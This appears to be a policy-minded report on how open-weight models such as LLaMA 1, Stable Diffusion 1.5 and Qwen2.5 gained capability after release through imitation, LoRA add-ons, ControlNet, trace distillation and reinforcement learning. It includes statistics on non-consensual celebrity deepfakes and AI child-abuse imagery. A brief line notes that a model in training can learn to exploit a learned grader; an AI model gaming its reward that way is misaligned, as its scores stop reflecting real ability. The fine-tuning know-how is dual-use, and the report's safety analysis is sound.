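A smaller experiment in the same paper is more worrying for a release decision. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on nothing else. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B's score rose from 17 to 22 and LLaMA 13B's from 20 to 27, against ChatGPT's 31. Training on broad imitation data had lowered their scores to 10 and 15. Someone with a dangerous purpose rarely needs a model that equals ChatGPT at everything, and improving one narrow skill in this way may be enough.

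Meta's own results suggest that those 6,000 pairs may not have needed to teach the models any facts. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that announced the models, reported Natural Questions scores of 16.8 and 20.1 for the two sizes when the prompt contained no examples. With 64 examples in the prompt and no further training, the scores were 26.1 and 31.9, both higher than the fine-tuned models reached. The test set-ups may differ in detail, but most likely the answers were in the weights from the start, and both the fine-tuning and the prompt examples showed the models what a short factual answer looks like. That would also explain why chat training lowered the score, since the test marks exact matches and chat training rewards long replies.

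### Training on explanations

Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they had collected data in simple ways and that other methods might work better. Microsoft's Orca, a 13-billion-parameter derivative of LLaMA announced in June 2023, became the best-known response based on a different method. Its developers asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to explain their reasoning step by step, and trained Orca on the explanations as well as the answers.

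The training objective is the same as Alpaca's, but the training text now contains more to learn from. A student trained only on the teacher's conclusions can lower its loss by learning what conclusions tend to look like, but if the text includes the intermediate steps, the student also has to predict each step, and getting them right requires something closer to the procedure itself. Microsoft reported that Orca did far better than Vicuna 13B on reasoning tests. Both models are derivatives of LLaMA, so this comparison doesn't measure the gain over the original weights.

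Orca makes it hard to maintain that imitation can only copy style. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about knowledge, because explaining how to reason through a question doesn't supply facts the student model never learned. Orca was also trained on millions of examples, and Gudibande and colleagues had allowed that imitation might work broadly with a very large and varied dataset.

The MMLU results are harder to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues measured a twelve-point gain for LLaMA 7B after training it on ShareGPT conversations, but Gudibande and colleagues found no gain, though they started from the same weights and used similar conversations. The amount of data probably explains some of the difference and the training settings may explain the rest, but neither team ran an experiment to separate the two effects.

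The 2023 results show that instruction following improved greatly and quickly, and that the ability to run the model on ordinary hardware improved even faster. Reasoning improved when the training data contained reasoning. There is little evidence that anyone added much factual knowledge. The strongest evidence is the MMLU gains, but better use of existing knowledge could also explain them.

### Why the record stops

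On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which it had pretrained on 40% more data than LLaMA 1 and licensed for many commercial uses. Developers then had little reason to stay with a leaked model that they couldn't legally sell. The Vicuna team built version 1.5, out by August, on Llama 2. Meta also built its programming model, Code Llama, on Llama 2, releasing the first sizes that August and a 70-billion-parameter version in January 2024. Gains from Llama 2 and the models built on it don't count towards LLaMA 1.

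So LLaMA 1 was the obvious model to build on for less than five months, which is too short to show how capable it could have become.

### What Meta could have foreseen

The leak was predictable because each approved applicant received a complete copy of the files, and only one had to share it. Anyone planning a restricted release of downloadable weights should probably treat it as a public one.

Meta could also have predicted the gain in following instructions, because it had already measured a version of it. In a single, brief fine-tuning experiment, Touvron and colleagues raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9% and made the model better at following instructions. Self-Instruct and text-davinci-003 both existed before LLaMA came out, so everything needed to build Alpaca was available on release day. Gerganov had been writing llama.cpp's underlying library since the previous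 September.

The same paper contained hints about how much of the model's ability was unused. On HumanEval, LLaMA 65B solved 23.7% of the problems in a single attempt and 79.3% in at least one of 100 attempts. Touvron and colleagues also quoted results showing that Google's PaLM models had improved substantially after further training on code or mathematics. They noted that fine-tuning on code could raise LLaMA's scores too, but left that to others.

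Meta could not have known about some of the developments that later helped people improve LLaMA. OpenAI released GPT-4, which wrote the best of the explanations used to train Orca, less than three weeks after LLaMA came out. QLoRA, which made it possible to fine-tune the 65B model on a single graphics processor, was published in May. There were so many ShareGPT conversations only because ChatGPT had become so popular.

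The size of the gains was the hardest part to forecast, even where their direction was clear. If a developer had used Meta's 5.5-point MMLU gain as the allowance for the whole family, it would have covered Alpaca's gains at both sizes but less than half of what Vicuna 7B gained within four months.

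## The longest case: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its years of extensions

Most of LLaMA 1's users switched to other models within five months. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, still had more than two million downloads a month three years after the New York company Runway published its weights in October 2022. During those years, outsiders added several functions that the model lacked at release.

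According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers made version 1.5 by training version 1.2 for another 595,000 steps on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. The pictures came from LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned images scraped from the web.

### How an image diffusion model works

In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the network has to predict what was added. Training reduces

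loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²,

where ε is the noise, *z*ₜ is the picture after *t* rounds of it, *c* is the caption and ε_θ is the network's guess. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually over a few dozen steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 64 by 64 instead of 512 by 512, which helps it run on home computers. At release, users steered it mainly with words. The prompt "a dog on a beach" produces a plausible dog, but no description will reliably produce one particular dog or put its paws in an exact place.

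### Five additions to the same weights

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) came out in August 2022, two months before version 1.5, and solved the first of these problems. The method takes three to five photographs of a subject, such as a dog, and captions each one "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with almost no meaning of its own. It then fine-tunes every layer for about 1,000 steps, which took five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

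Trained this way, a model can start to draw every dog as that dog. To prevent this, the researchers had the original model generate about 1,000 ordinary dogs first, and trained on both sets:

loss = error on the subject's photographs + *λ* · error on the model's own pictures of dogs.

The DreamBooth researchers tested 30 subjects, all objects or animals, although nothing in the method excludes people. Raters preferred DreamBooth's likenesses in 68% of comparisons, against 22% for Textual Inversion, a method from the same month that learns a new word without changing the network. Many later projects used DreamBooth. One of them, *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024), applied fine-tuning to the heritage of the gaúchos, the horsemen of southern Brazil, and notes that the standard DreamBooth script runs on version 1.5.

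DreamBooth in its original form produces a full copy of the model for each subject, and each copy takes up a couple of gigabytes. A LoRA file holds only the add-on, so it is small enough to share easily, and it usually works on other derivatives of the same base model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes uploaders who reported training with as few as 20 pictures, and a tutorial that promised a finished file in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The paper also cites a count of more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

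ControlNet, from February 2023, dealt with layout. The user supplies a second picture, such as a stick-figure pose, an outline or a map of depth, and the generated image follows it. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, froze the original network, copied about half of its blocks and trained only the copy. For a block *F* with frozen weights Θ and copied weights Θ′, the output becomes

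*y* = *F*(*x*; Θ) + *Z*₂(*F*(*x* + *Z*₁(*c*); Θ′)),

where *x* is the block's input and *c* now carries the control picture. *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At first, therefore, the second term is zero and the extended model produces exactly what the original did. The connections can still learn, because the correction to a weight depends on the signal entering its layer, and the signal entering *Z*₂ isn't zero. When the researchers started these layers from random values instead, the results fell to about the level of a far simpler design, apparently because the early noise had wrecked the copy.

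Training recovered recognizable shapes from as few as 1,000 example pictures and improved with more. In one test the researchers trained a depth control on 200,000 pictures, using a single consumer graphics card for five days. Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, had built its own depth model with more than 12 million pictures and thousands of processor-hours. After studying examples from both, twelve people could tell the outputs apart with only 52% precision, about what guessing would give. (This test used Stable Diffusion 2, whose main network has the same layout as that of version 1.5.)

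For thousands of training steps, the model's images did not follow the control picture, and then they abruptly began to, at step 6,133 in one run. This should worry anyone who tests models before release, because an evaluator who had stopped that run at step 5,000 would have concluded that the weights couldn't learn the skill.

A trained ControlNet also worked without further training on Comic Diffusion and Protogen, two derivatives made by hobbyists. *OmniControlNet* (2024) points out that each kind of control needs its own ControlNet, and proposes a combined one for version 1.5. The technique is still in use, and *Text2Thermal* (2026) attaches a ControlNet to a frozen diffusion model to control the layout of synthetic thermal images.

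*AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added movement in July 2023 with a separate module trained on video to learn how one frame follows another. A user inserts the module into an image model that somebody has already personalised, for example to produce cartoons or oil paintings, and gets short animations in that model's style. The person who personalised the model does not have to do anything. Small LoRA files add camera movements such as zooming and rolling.

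In November 2023 Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, made generation faster. They distilled the many small steps of noise removal into a few large ones and stored the change as a LoRA file. Because a LoRA is a set of numbers to add to the weights, a user can combine it with another:

new weights = original weights + *a* · (style add-on) + *b* · (speed add-on).

*A Unified Module for Accelerating STABLE-DIFFUSION* (2024) reports that the method works on version 1.5 and on the larger SDXL, though each needs its own file. Combinations like this don't always work well. *CCM* (2023) reports that ordinary ControlNets attached to a few-step model still controlled the general content but often produced unrealistic pictures.

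### Why no release-day benchmark would have shown this

Developers usually score image models on how realistic their pictures are and how well they match the prompt. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala scored Stable Diffusion alone and with a ControlNet that followed a map of the scene. The score for matching the prompt was 0.26 both times, and the aesthetic score went from 6.32 to 6.31. FID, which measures distance from real pictures (lower is better), worsened from 6.09 to 15.27, perhaps because the model now had to fit each picture to a given layout. ControlNet was one of the most useful additions to these weights, but the standard scores show either no improvement or a decline.

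The record curve described earlier also misses new functions, because it follows one test over time. Stable Diffusion gained functions that no test yet measured. Ruiz and colleagues had to build their own dataset and scoring method because, as far as they knew, nobody had tackled the task before. A release margin set in benchmark points therefore doesn't allow for new functions. To allow for them, a developer has to ask what people could attach to the model and what the result would let them do.

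Runway could have predicted some of these extensions when it released the model in October 2022, because DreamBooth had already been published. ControlNet and AnimateDiff would have been harder to predict in detail, but Runway could easily have guessed that people would want to control poses and generate video.

All five additions were available within thirteen months of release. After that, users of version 1.5 mostly added more files made with existing methods.

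### Documented harm

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 variants on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people. These variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and four in five were LoRA files. In a separate sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the 2,083 variants depicting real people targeted women, and they found no sign that any of the subjects had consented. At least one person on Civitai's list had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

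One account had uploaded 975 of the variants, so banning a few prolific users would reduce the supply. However, almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one variant each.

These figures cover every version of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, so version 1.5's share is unknown. In the hand-labelled sample, 29% of Flux variants depicted real people, compared with 7.3% of Stable Diffusion variants. The study also counts public models rather than pictures, and one model can make any number of pictures.

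The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, first studied AI-generated material in 2023. Its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) describes a dark-web forum where users posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 were. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. It reports 3,443 videos that year, up from 13 the year before.

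AnimateDiff probably contributed little to the jump in videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that much more capable open video models became available in 2025, and that the totals also depend on where analysts look. The charity's work does establish that offenders prefer open models, whose use no provider can moderate or log. Small add-on files also make removal harder, because people can share them privately after a site deletes them.

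### Withdrawal, and the copies that remained

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found hundreds of known child abuse images in the LAION data, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Courthouse News quotes their study as recommending that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 "where feasible" unless someone had added safety measures.

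Runway took its copy off Hugging Face about eight months later, in late August 2024. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum thought their questions had prompted the removal. By then the model was nearly two years old, and Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had 11,100 likes.

Runway's removal of the original changed little except the download address. An identical copy was on the same site by 7 September. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, run by community members, labels it "legacy deprecated". Companies also had converted versions. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov* were both still online in September 2025, and the maintainers of the OpenVINO version had added files to it after Runway's withdrawal.

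### Who still used it, and why

By the end of August 2024, users could choose SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux, all newer and stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yet Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 had over three million monthly downloads on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, against 1.1 million for the main version of Flux. The community copy of 1.5 had 3.77 million monthly downloads in late April 2025. By 4 November that had fallen by more than a third, to 2.36 million, which was still high for a three-year-old model.

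Download counts don't show how many people use the model, because automated programs fetch the same files repeatedly, while someone who saved the model in 2022 and still uses that copy isn't counted. There is evidence that the model is still available in 2026, but not that people still use it. The uploader of one surviving copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, notes that the model is "several major generational upgrades behind".

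The extensions gave people a reason to stay with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A LoRA or ControlNet adds numbers to particular layers, so it works only with models that have those layers. Users who moved to SDXL had to leave their extensions behind, and many of these were made by strangers who had not shared the training images needed to remake them. Version 1.5 was also small enough to run on modest computers.

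Some users stayed for a worse reason, to generate explicit imagery. Stability AI filtered the training data of later versions more heavily, and the Stanford study reported that users disliked the result. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* repeats the study's description of an older, lightly filtered version as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". We can't tell from download figures how much each motive mattered, but a model that was better in other ways was no substitute for users who wanted explicit imagery.

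### What carries over to language models

People who use open-weight language models can share work in almost the same way. LoRA was used for language models before image models, and one group can train an add-on that anyone else with the same base model can download. Language models can also gain new functions without any rise in the scores that the developer measured at release.

The small amount of data needed is a less reliable guide to what language models could learn. Twenty photographs can teach an image model a face because it already knows how to draw heads, skin and light, and the result only has to look right to a viewer. Hacking a computer system takes a long series of correct steps. Twenty examples might teach a language model the format of an attack, as the imitation experiments with LLaMA suggest, but they would be unlikely to teach it a skill it lacked.

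Users of language models can also usually switch to a newer model more easily. They can reuse most of their prompts unchanged, and a team that kept its training data can repeat its fine-tuning, as Vicuna's developers did when they moved to Llama 2. Users could still stay with an old language model for years if it had an add-on that nobody could rebuild, or if newer models refused some of their requests or lacked information they wanted.

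## Adding reasoning by training on a stronger model's worked solutions

Orca, the LLaMA derivative that Microsoft trained on GPT-4's explanations in 2023, reasoned better than derivatives trained on answers alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek took the idea much further in January 2025, when it released six derivatives of existing Qwen and Llama models alongside R1, its own reasoning model. It had trained the derivatives on long solutions generated during R1's development. The derivative of Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024. Alibaba's own version of that model, released four months earlier, solved about a quarter at best.

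### How the method works

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer, in which it tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints one from the training data, for a contest problem about a sum of square roots. The model first treats the sum as the length of a path, then switches to calculus and reduces the problem to finding a whole number *n* for which *n*⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. It writes that this seems too simple and rechecks its steps, both of which a textbook solution would leave out, before factoring 289 and reaching *n* = 12.

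DeepSeek's procedure had four steps:

1. It collected problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, with full traces.
3. DeepSeek kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. A program checked most of them, and another DeepSeek model compared the rest with a reference answer. It also threw out traces that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages.
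4. It fine-tuned the older models on what remained, going through the data two or three times.

This process produced about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, for a total of 804,745. The examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all, roughly a thousand times as much text as Alpaca's training data. The training objective, predicting the teacher's next token, is the same as Alpaca's.

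DeepSeek compared the six derivatives with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than with the models it had started from. For the 32B model, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a starting score for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, the best one available on release day. The table's 32B row shows that score, followed by an arrow and DeepSeek's score after training. The other rows give only the score after training.

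| Starting model | Released | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 26.7 → 72.6 | 84.0 → 94.3 | 49.0 → 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

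GPT-4o, a leading hosted model when most of these weights came out, scored 9.3%, 74.6% and 49.9% on the same tests. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter derivative scored higher than it on both mathematics tests.

These scores also understate what further training could get from the weights. DeepSeek stopped after fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to others, although it expected that step to raise the scores substantially.

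It did try reinforcement learning *instead* of distillation. Starting from the same Qwen2.5-32B base, DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RLVR on mathematics, code and science problems, with no teacher. The result scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, below the distilled model on all three. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, it scored 40.2% against 57.2%. So for a model of this size, copying a strong teacher worked better than learning by trial and error, and DeepSeek describes it as far cheaper too. (Somebody had to pay for the teacher first. R1 started from a base model with 671 billion parameters.)

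### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues got most of this gain with 1,000 examples instead of 800,000. They started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. To narrow the set, they dropped questions that Qwen2.5's 7B or 32B model could already answer, favoured long traces, and spread the selection over 50 subject areas. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

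In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 mathematics problems from tens of millions, keeping ones that even strong reasoning models often failed. They collected solutions from R1, other models and people, and chose those that explained each step and included frequent checks. They trained the same Qwen model on this set and on two much larger public datasets, one of 114,000 R1 traces from the OpenThoughts project and one of 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions from the NuminaMath collection.

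| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as tested by Muennighoff and colleagues | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with forced longer thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| None, as tested by Ye and colleagues | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
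| OpenThoughts, first large dataset | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

The NuminaMath row is the one I'd put in front of anyone who thinks that any pile of correct solutions will do.

Training on 100,000 conventional solutions made the model worse on every test, while training on 817 long ones greatly improved it. The long solutions seem to help because they include the trying and checking that conventional solutions leave out.

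According to the s1 figures, training on 1,000 examples and forcing the model to think longer produced about two thirds of the AIME gain that DeepSeek got from 800,000 examples. Both teams conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still interprets the s1 result this way.

Ye and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. It scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500. Alibaba had improved the pretraining data between the two versions, particularly in mathematics and code, so the difference most likely comes from what each model had learned in pretraining. A developer therefore can't assume that the same training would improve every old model as much as it improved the newer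 one.

### Longer thinking at answer time

Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long the model thinks, with a method they call budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special marker between its thinking and its answer. The software can insert that marker early to shorten the thinking, or block it and insert the word "Wait" to lengthen the thinking. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" when the software inserted "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and found three.

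Forcing raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of thirty. The gains levelled off after about six insertions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. More importantly, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers allowed more thinking, over a wide range of lengths. The original Qwen model had no comparable way to use extra computing, and it still scored below s1 when the researchers took the most common of up to 64 separate answers.

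Since nobody can cap how long a downloaded copy thinks, an evaluator should test at the length where the score stops rising.

### Which teacher, and which data

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to find out what makes a good training set of worked solutions. In each experiment, they changed one step in making the set, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

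Training on solutions from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, improved models more than training on R1's solutions, although QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on the same tests. This makes forecasting harder, because the strength of next year's models won't directly predict how much other models can gain from their solutions. It also limits what closed developers can prevent by guarding their models' outputs, since a teacher model this good was free to download.

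Having the teacher answer each question up to 16 times was a good way to enlarge the dataset. Questions from the one or two best sources worked better than questions mixed from eight or sixteen sources. None of the methods for filtering out bad answers helped significantly, which suggests that DeepSeek's third step may have mattered little.

Other results support this. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained on traces ending in wrong answers were closely similar to models trained on traces ending in right ones. If this holds more widely, distillation could work in fields without an answer key, where RLVR cannot. However, the experiments covered only mathematics, code and science questions, and a wrong trace from a strong teacher still contains much sound reasoning.

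The OpenThoughts project also produced close to a record curve for fixed weights. Successive datasets, all made after R1's release in January 2025, raised 7B models' scores on AIME 2024 from 14.3% to 29.3%, then 60.7%, and by June 69.0%. The one-month plateau that Vake and colleagues saw in 2024 doesn't apply here. Each dataset was larger than the last, from 17,000 examples up to 1.2 million, and the recipe also improved.

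Results from the first of those datasets complicate the claim that a few examples are enough. According to figures collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, a 32B model trained on its 17,000 traces scored 63.3%. The 7B model scored 14.3% after the same training, no better than the 15.0% that Guha and colleagues report for the model before that training. Small datasets seem to work on models that are already strong, while smaller models need far more data.

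### How far to trust the scores

AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics tests. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found a wide spread in AIME 2025 scores for DeepSeek's own 70B derivative. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per problem, which removes most of this noise, but the s1 scores come from a single attempt.

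Training itself also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, found that repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed changed accuracy more than any change to the data or recipe did. All three repeats still reasoned entirely in Greek and at nearly the same length, so the manner of reasoning transferred much more reliably than the accuracy.

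Test set-ups also differ, so the same model can get different scores. The two baselines for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are 26.7% and 16.5%. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reports 49.1% for its 7B derivative, while Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for the same model.

The main finding still holds, because gains of 30 to 50 points are too large for such noise to explain and also appear on newer problems. On AIME 2025, held months after Alibaba released the weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% after training on the final OpenThoughts data. But the noise is too large to show whether s1 or LIMO is better, and anyone choosing a margin shouldn't read much into a difference of five points.

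The gains also vary by task. DeepSeek's 1.5B derivative beat GPT-4o at mathematics but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against GPT-4o's 49.9%, and about half as well as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench. The 32B model gained 46 points on AIME but 13 on GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, did not improve. On its multiple-choice part, Guha and colleagues report 12.7% for the untouched 7B model and 10.2% for their best derivative, and none of the seven other reasoning models in their comparison beat 12.7% either. Scores this low may be close to guessing, so the test could miss a small improvement. Still, the pattern fits what the LLaMA experiments suggested in 2023, that training on traces helps a model work with what it knows but gives it few new facts. This method is more likely to help a model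 with a dangerous task that consists of long chains of deduction or debugging than with one that depends on obscure laboratory knowledge.

### Newer teachers, older weights

Whether a released model keeps gaining capability this way depends on how much later teachers can improve the same weights. One early comparison suggests that a later teacher can help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team made s1.1 by replacing Gemini's traces with R1's. Muennighoff and colleagues call s1.1 better than the original.

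*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model from September 2024, on traces from three much newer models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The model's score on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, compared with only 3.43% after training on questions and answers without traces. On the harder MATH test the traces added little, with scores of 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone.

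The large GSM8K gain starts from a score below 1%, which mostly reflects a raw base model's failure to answer in the required form. The proper baseline is the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which Meta published on the same day. The experiment shows that newer hosted models can teach old weights, but it included no teacher from the time of R1 or QwQ, so it doesn't show whether the newer models teach them more than R1 or QwQ could. Training Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, separately with the older and the newer teachers, would be a simple test.

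Zhang and colleagues' boundary is the best broader evidence, and it showed little systematic improvement for smaller models up to March 2026. It seems that growth from this method continued until at least mid-2025, and that nobody has shown a second jump of similar size since.

### Why a test on release day would have missed it

When DeepSeek published its derivatives, Llama 3.1 had been out for six months, the Qwen2.5 models for four months and Llama 3.3 for about six weeks. All of them gained capability on the same day. The lag depended mainly on when a suitable teacher model became available, so a developer can't use these lags to predict when the next gain will come.

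An evaluator testing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 could have taken a majority vote over many sampled answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the best public solutions. Judging by later experiments on Qwen2.5, neither would have revealed much, because majority voting fell short and conventional solutions made the model worse. The evaluator had no long reasoning traces to train on. OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, that September but hid its traces. Guha and colleagues point out that this kind of distillation became possible once users could see the traces of Gemini, QwQ and R1.

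Llama 3.3 is a partial exception, because by its release in December 2024 people could already read reasoning traces from a preview version of QwQ. Sky-T1, a 32B model trained on 17,000 examples from that preview, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. Meta could have run a similar experiment and found some of the gain before release.

Even the evaluator in July could have afforded to pay mathematicians to write a thousand solutions with all their wrong turns left in. But hardly anyone at the time had reason to think so few examples would work, when the usual datasets had 100,000 or more.

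A developer can now run all of these recipes before releasing a model. Many newer models, including gpt-oss, are already trained to reason at length when they are released, so their initial scores include much of this gain.

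## Reinforcement learning on released models, and whether pretraining limits it

Unlike the distillation DeepSeek used, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't require a stronger model to learn from. It needs only problems, a program that can check answers, and a model that already solves some of the problems. Because the model must already have some success, many researchers suspect that RLVR only brings out abilities acquired in pretraining. If so, a developer could find the limit of what RLVR can add before release by sampling the model many times.

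### How RLVR works

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward *r*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software compares each reward with the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the better answers and less likely to write the worse ones.

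The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65. Training therefore responds most strongly to the rarer kind of answer in the group, whether right or wrong.

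If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. Such groups are the main mechanical reason to expect a ceiling, since the model gets no signal from the hardest problems.

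An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so it takes less compute to run. Both algorithms use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, a program that scores answers gives the same answer the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is unaffected by flattery, whereas a model trained to grade answers has weaknesses that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

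### Runs on published Qwen weights

DeepSeek's RLVR run on Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. By March 2025, two other groups had beaten that score starting from the same weights.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported 50% after half as many steps and released its code and training data. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reported higher scores than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond after a tenth of the steps. It used plain PPO with simple rule-based rewards, and no penalty for drifting away from the original model. (Steps are a rough measure of cost, because DAPO's method needs several times as many sampled answers per step as other algorithms.)

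Researchers have done similar work on small models. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) lists DeepScaleR, a project described in its title as using RL to take a 1.5-billion-parameter model past OpenAI's o1-preview. Another project, DeepCoder, applied RLVR to DeepSeek's distilled 14B model, so an old base can go through distillation and then RLVR.

Some of the reported gains are inflated because the starting scores are too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with the official figures for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat the original with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

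### Coding agents in 2026

By 2026 developers were using the same method to train agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs programs, and is rewarded if the project's tests pass at the end. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 16 tasks for each update, with 64 attempts at each task and up to 200 turns per attempt.

The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. *Orchard* (2026) raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model from 2025, from 22.0% to 67.5%. Fine-tuning took it to 64.3%, and RL added the last 3.2 points. In *SWE-Master* (2026), RL added somewhat more to a 4B model, raising it from 27.6% after fine-tuning to 33.4%. The models in *daVinci-Env* (2026) reached 62.4% and 66.0% with fine-tuning alone.

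RL can improve a model more when it comes first. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba ran RL on Qwen3-30B-A3B and raised its score on a multilingual version of the test from about 32% to 42%.

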